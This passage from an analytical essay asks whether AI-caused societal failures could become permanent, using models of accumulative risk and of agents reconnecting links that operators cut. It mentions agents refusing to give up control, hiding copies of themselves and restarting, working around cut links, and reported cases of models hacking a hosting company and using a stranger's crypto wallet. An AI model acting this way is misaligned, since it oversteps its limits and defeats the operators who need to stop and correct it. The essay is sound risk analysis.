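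Sienicki and Sienicki do not count handing decisions to AI as permanent, even on a large scale, if people can still take the decisions back. A parliament could check whether this is still possible by reversing one important delegation each year and seeing whether the change holds.

People choose to hand each task over to agents, but they might not be able to reverse those choices. Those who profit from the arrangement might block the change, or the agents might refuse to give up control. A country might also fear falling behind rivals that keep using agents, much as a user who is the only one to abandon a shared standard ends up worse off. A treaty could remove that last obstacle if governments still had the power to make one.

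### Small losses that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive risk comes from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

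A simple model shows how this could work. Let c be a society's recovery capacity, from 0 to 1. Failures strike n times a year, each destroys a share s of the capacity, and people rebuild at a rate r. On average,

dc/dt = r(1 − c) − nsc

so capacity settles at r / (r + ns). Suppose people rebuild at a rate of 20% a year and each failure destroys 10% of the capacity. With one failure a year, capacity settles at about 67%. With four, it settles at about 33%. If a society needs half its capacity to cope with a major failure, it is in danger once it suffers more than two small failures a year, although it could easily survive any one of them.

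In this model the damage is still reversible. If the failures stopped, capacity would climb from 33% back to 50% in about a year and a half. A permanent loss would require something more, such as a rebuilding rate that falls as capacity shrinks, as happens with a fish stock below its minimum viable level. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real society, so the model supports Kasirzadeh's mechanism but doesn't show that it is under way.

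### Agents that reconnect what people cut

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental losses of control from adversarial ones. Accidental ones should end when people break the links between the systems, so automatic circuit breakers suit them. An adversarial AI works against the response. It might hide copies of itself on consumer devices and restart them when the emergency measures end, so responders have to remove it before they reconnect anything.

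The distinction is harder to apply when the agents in a collective failure are capable and persistent, because an agent trying to finish a task may work around a cut link. If a hospital's ordering agent lost access to the shared registry, it might find the suppliers' addresses somewhere else and keep ordering.

Events in 2026 make this plausible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. In June, another OpenAI model used a stranger's crypto wallet because it needed tokens for a test. Both cases involved one company's systems, so they are evidence of how agents respond to obstacles, but not of how a large mixed group of agents would behave.

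A small amount of reconnection can defeat a circuit breaker. Suppose a failure keeps going as long as at least 20% of the links between agents work. Operators who cut 90% of the links leave 10%, and the failure stops. If the agents rebuild a quarter of the links that the operators cut, the share that works is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325

and the failure continues, although no agent is trying to resist anybody.

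Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types overlap. One of the accidental scenarios, "emergent autonomous dynamics", involves systems that coordinate across several kinds of infrastructure and seem hostile only because they are so complex. The distinction still helps if responders ask whether the agents accept a link being cut, since an agent that means no harm can still restore it. Operators can test this in a drill by cutting a link, telling the agents that the cut is deliberate, and counting how many restore it within a day.

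If agents do restore links, operators can withdraw what the agents cannot easily replace, such as their accounts or the model they run on. Persistent agents should be easier to find than an adversary because they have no reason to hide. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may not work if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

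### What each route to permanence needs

| Route | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|
| Deaths before the repair | Physical harm, such as deaths on an enormous scale and equipment out of use for years |
| Broken cryptography | Attackers who keep forging messages, and people who do not manage to exchange new keys in person |
| Institutions that no longer need people | Human choices to delegate, and people or agents who block any reversal |
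| Accumulated losses | Failures that keep coming, or a society that has become too weak to rebuild |
| Agents that reconnect | Misaligned agents that ignore people's instructions to stop |

Suppose supplies hold out, people agree on a remedy and carry it out, and the agents accept correction. Data that existed in only one place, like the South Korean officials' working notes, would still be gone, and disclosed secrets would stay disclosed. Rewriting lost software could take years. None of this would prevent people from running a civilisation in the meantime or improving it afterwards.

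The weakest assumption in this reasoning is that people know how to rebuild. Engineers alive today could write a new operating system or ordering program, because many have done similar work by hand. If agents wrote nearly all software for several decades, the next generation might have to learn programming from old books while the systems were down. The American government took years to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. A society that could not wait that long would suffer deaths and physical damage, so the failure would no longer be purely digital.
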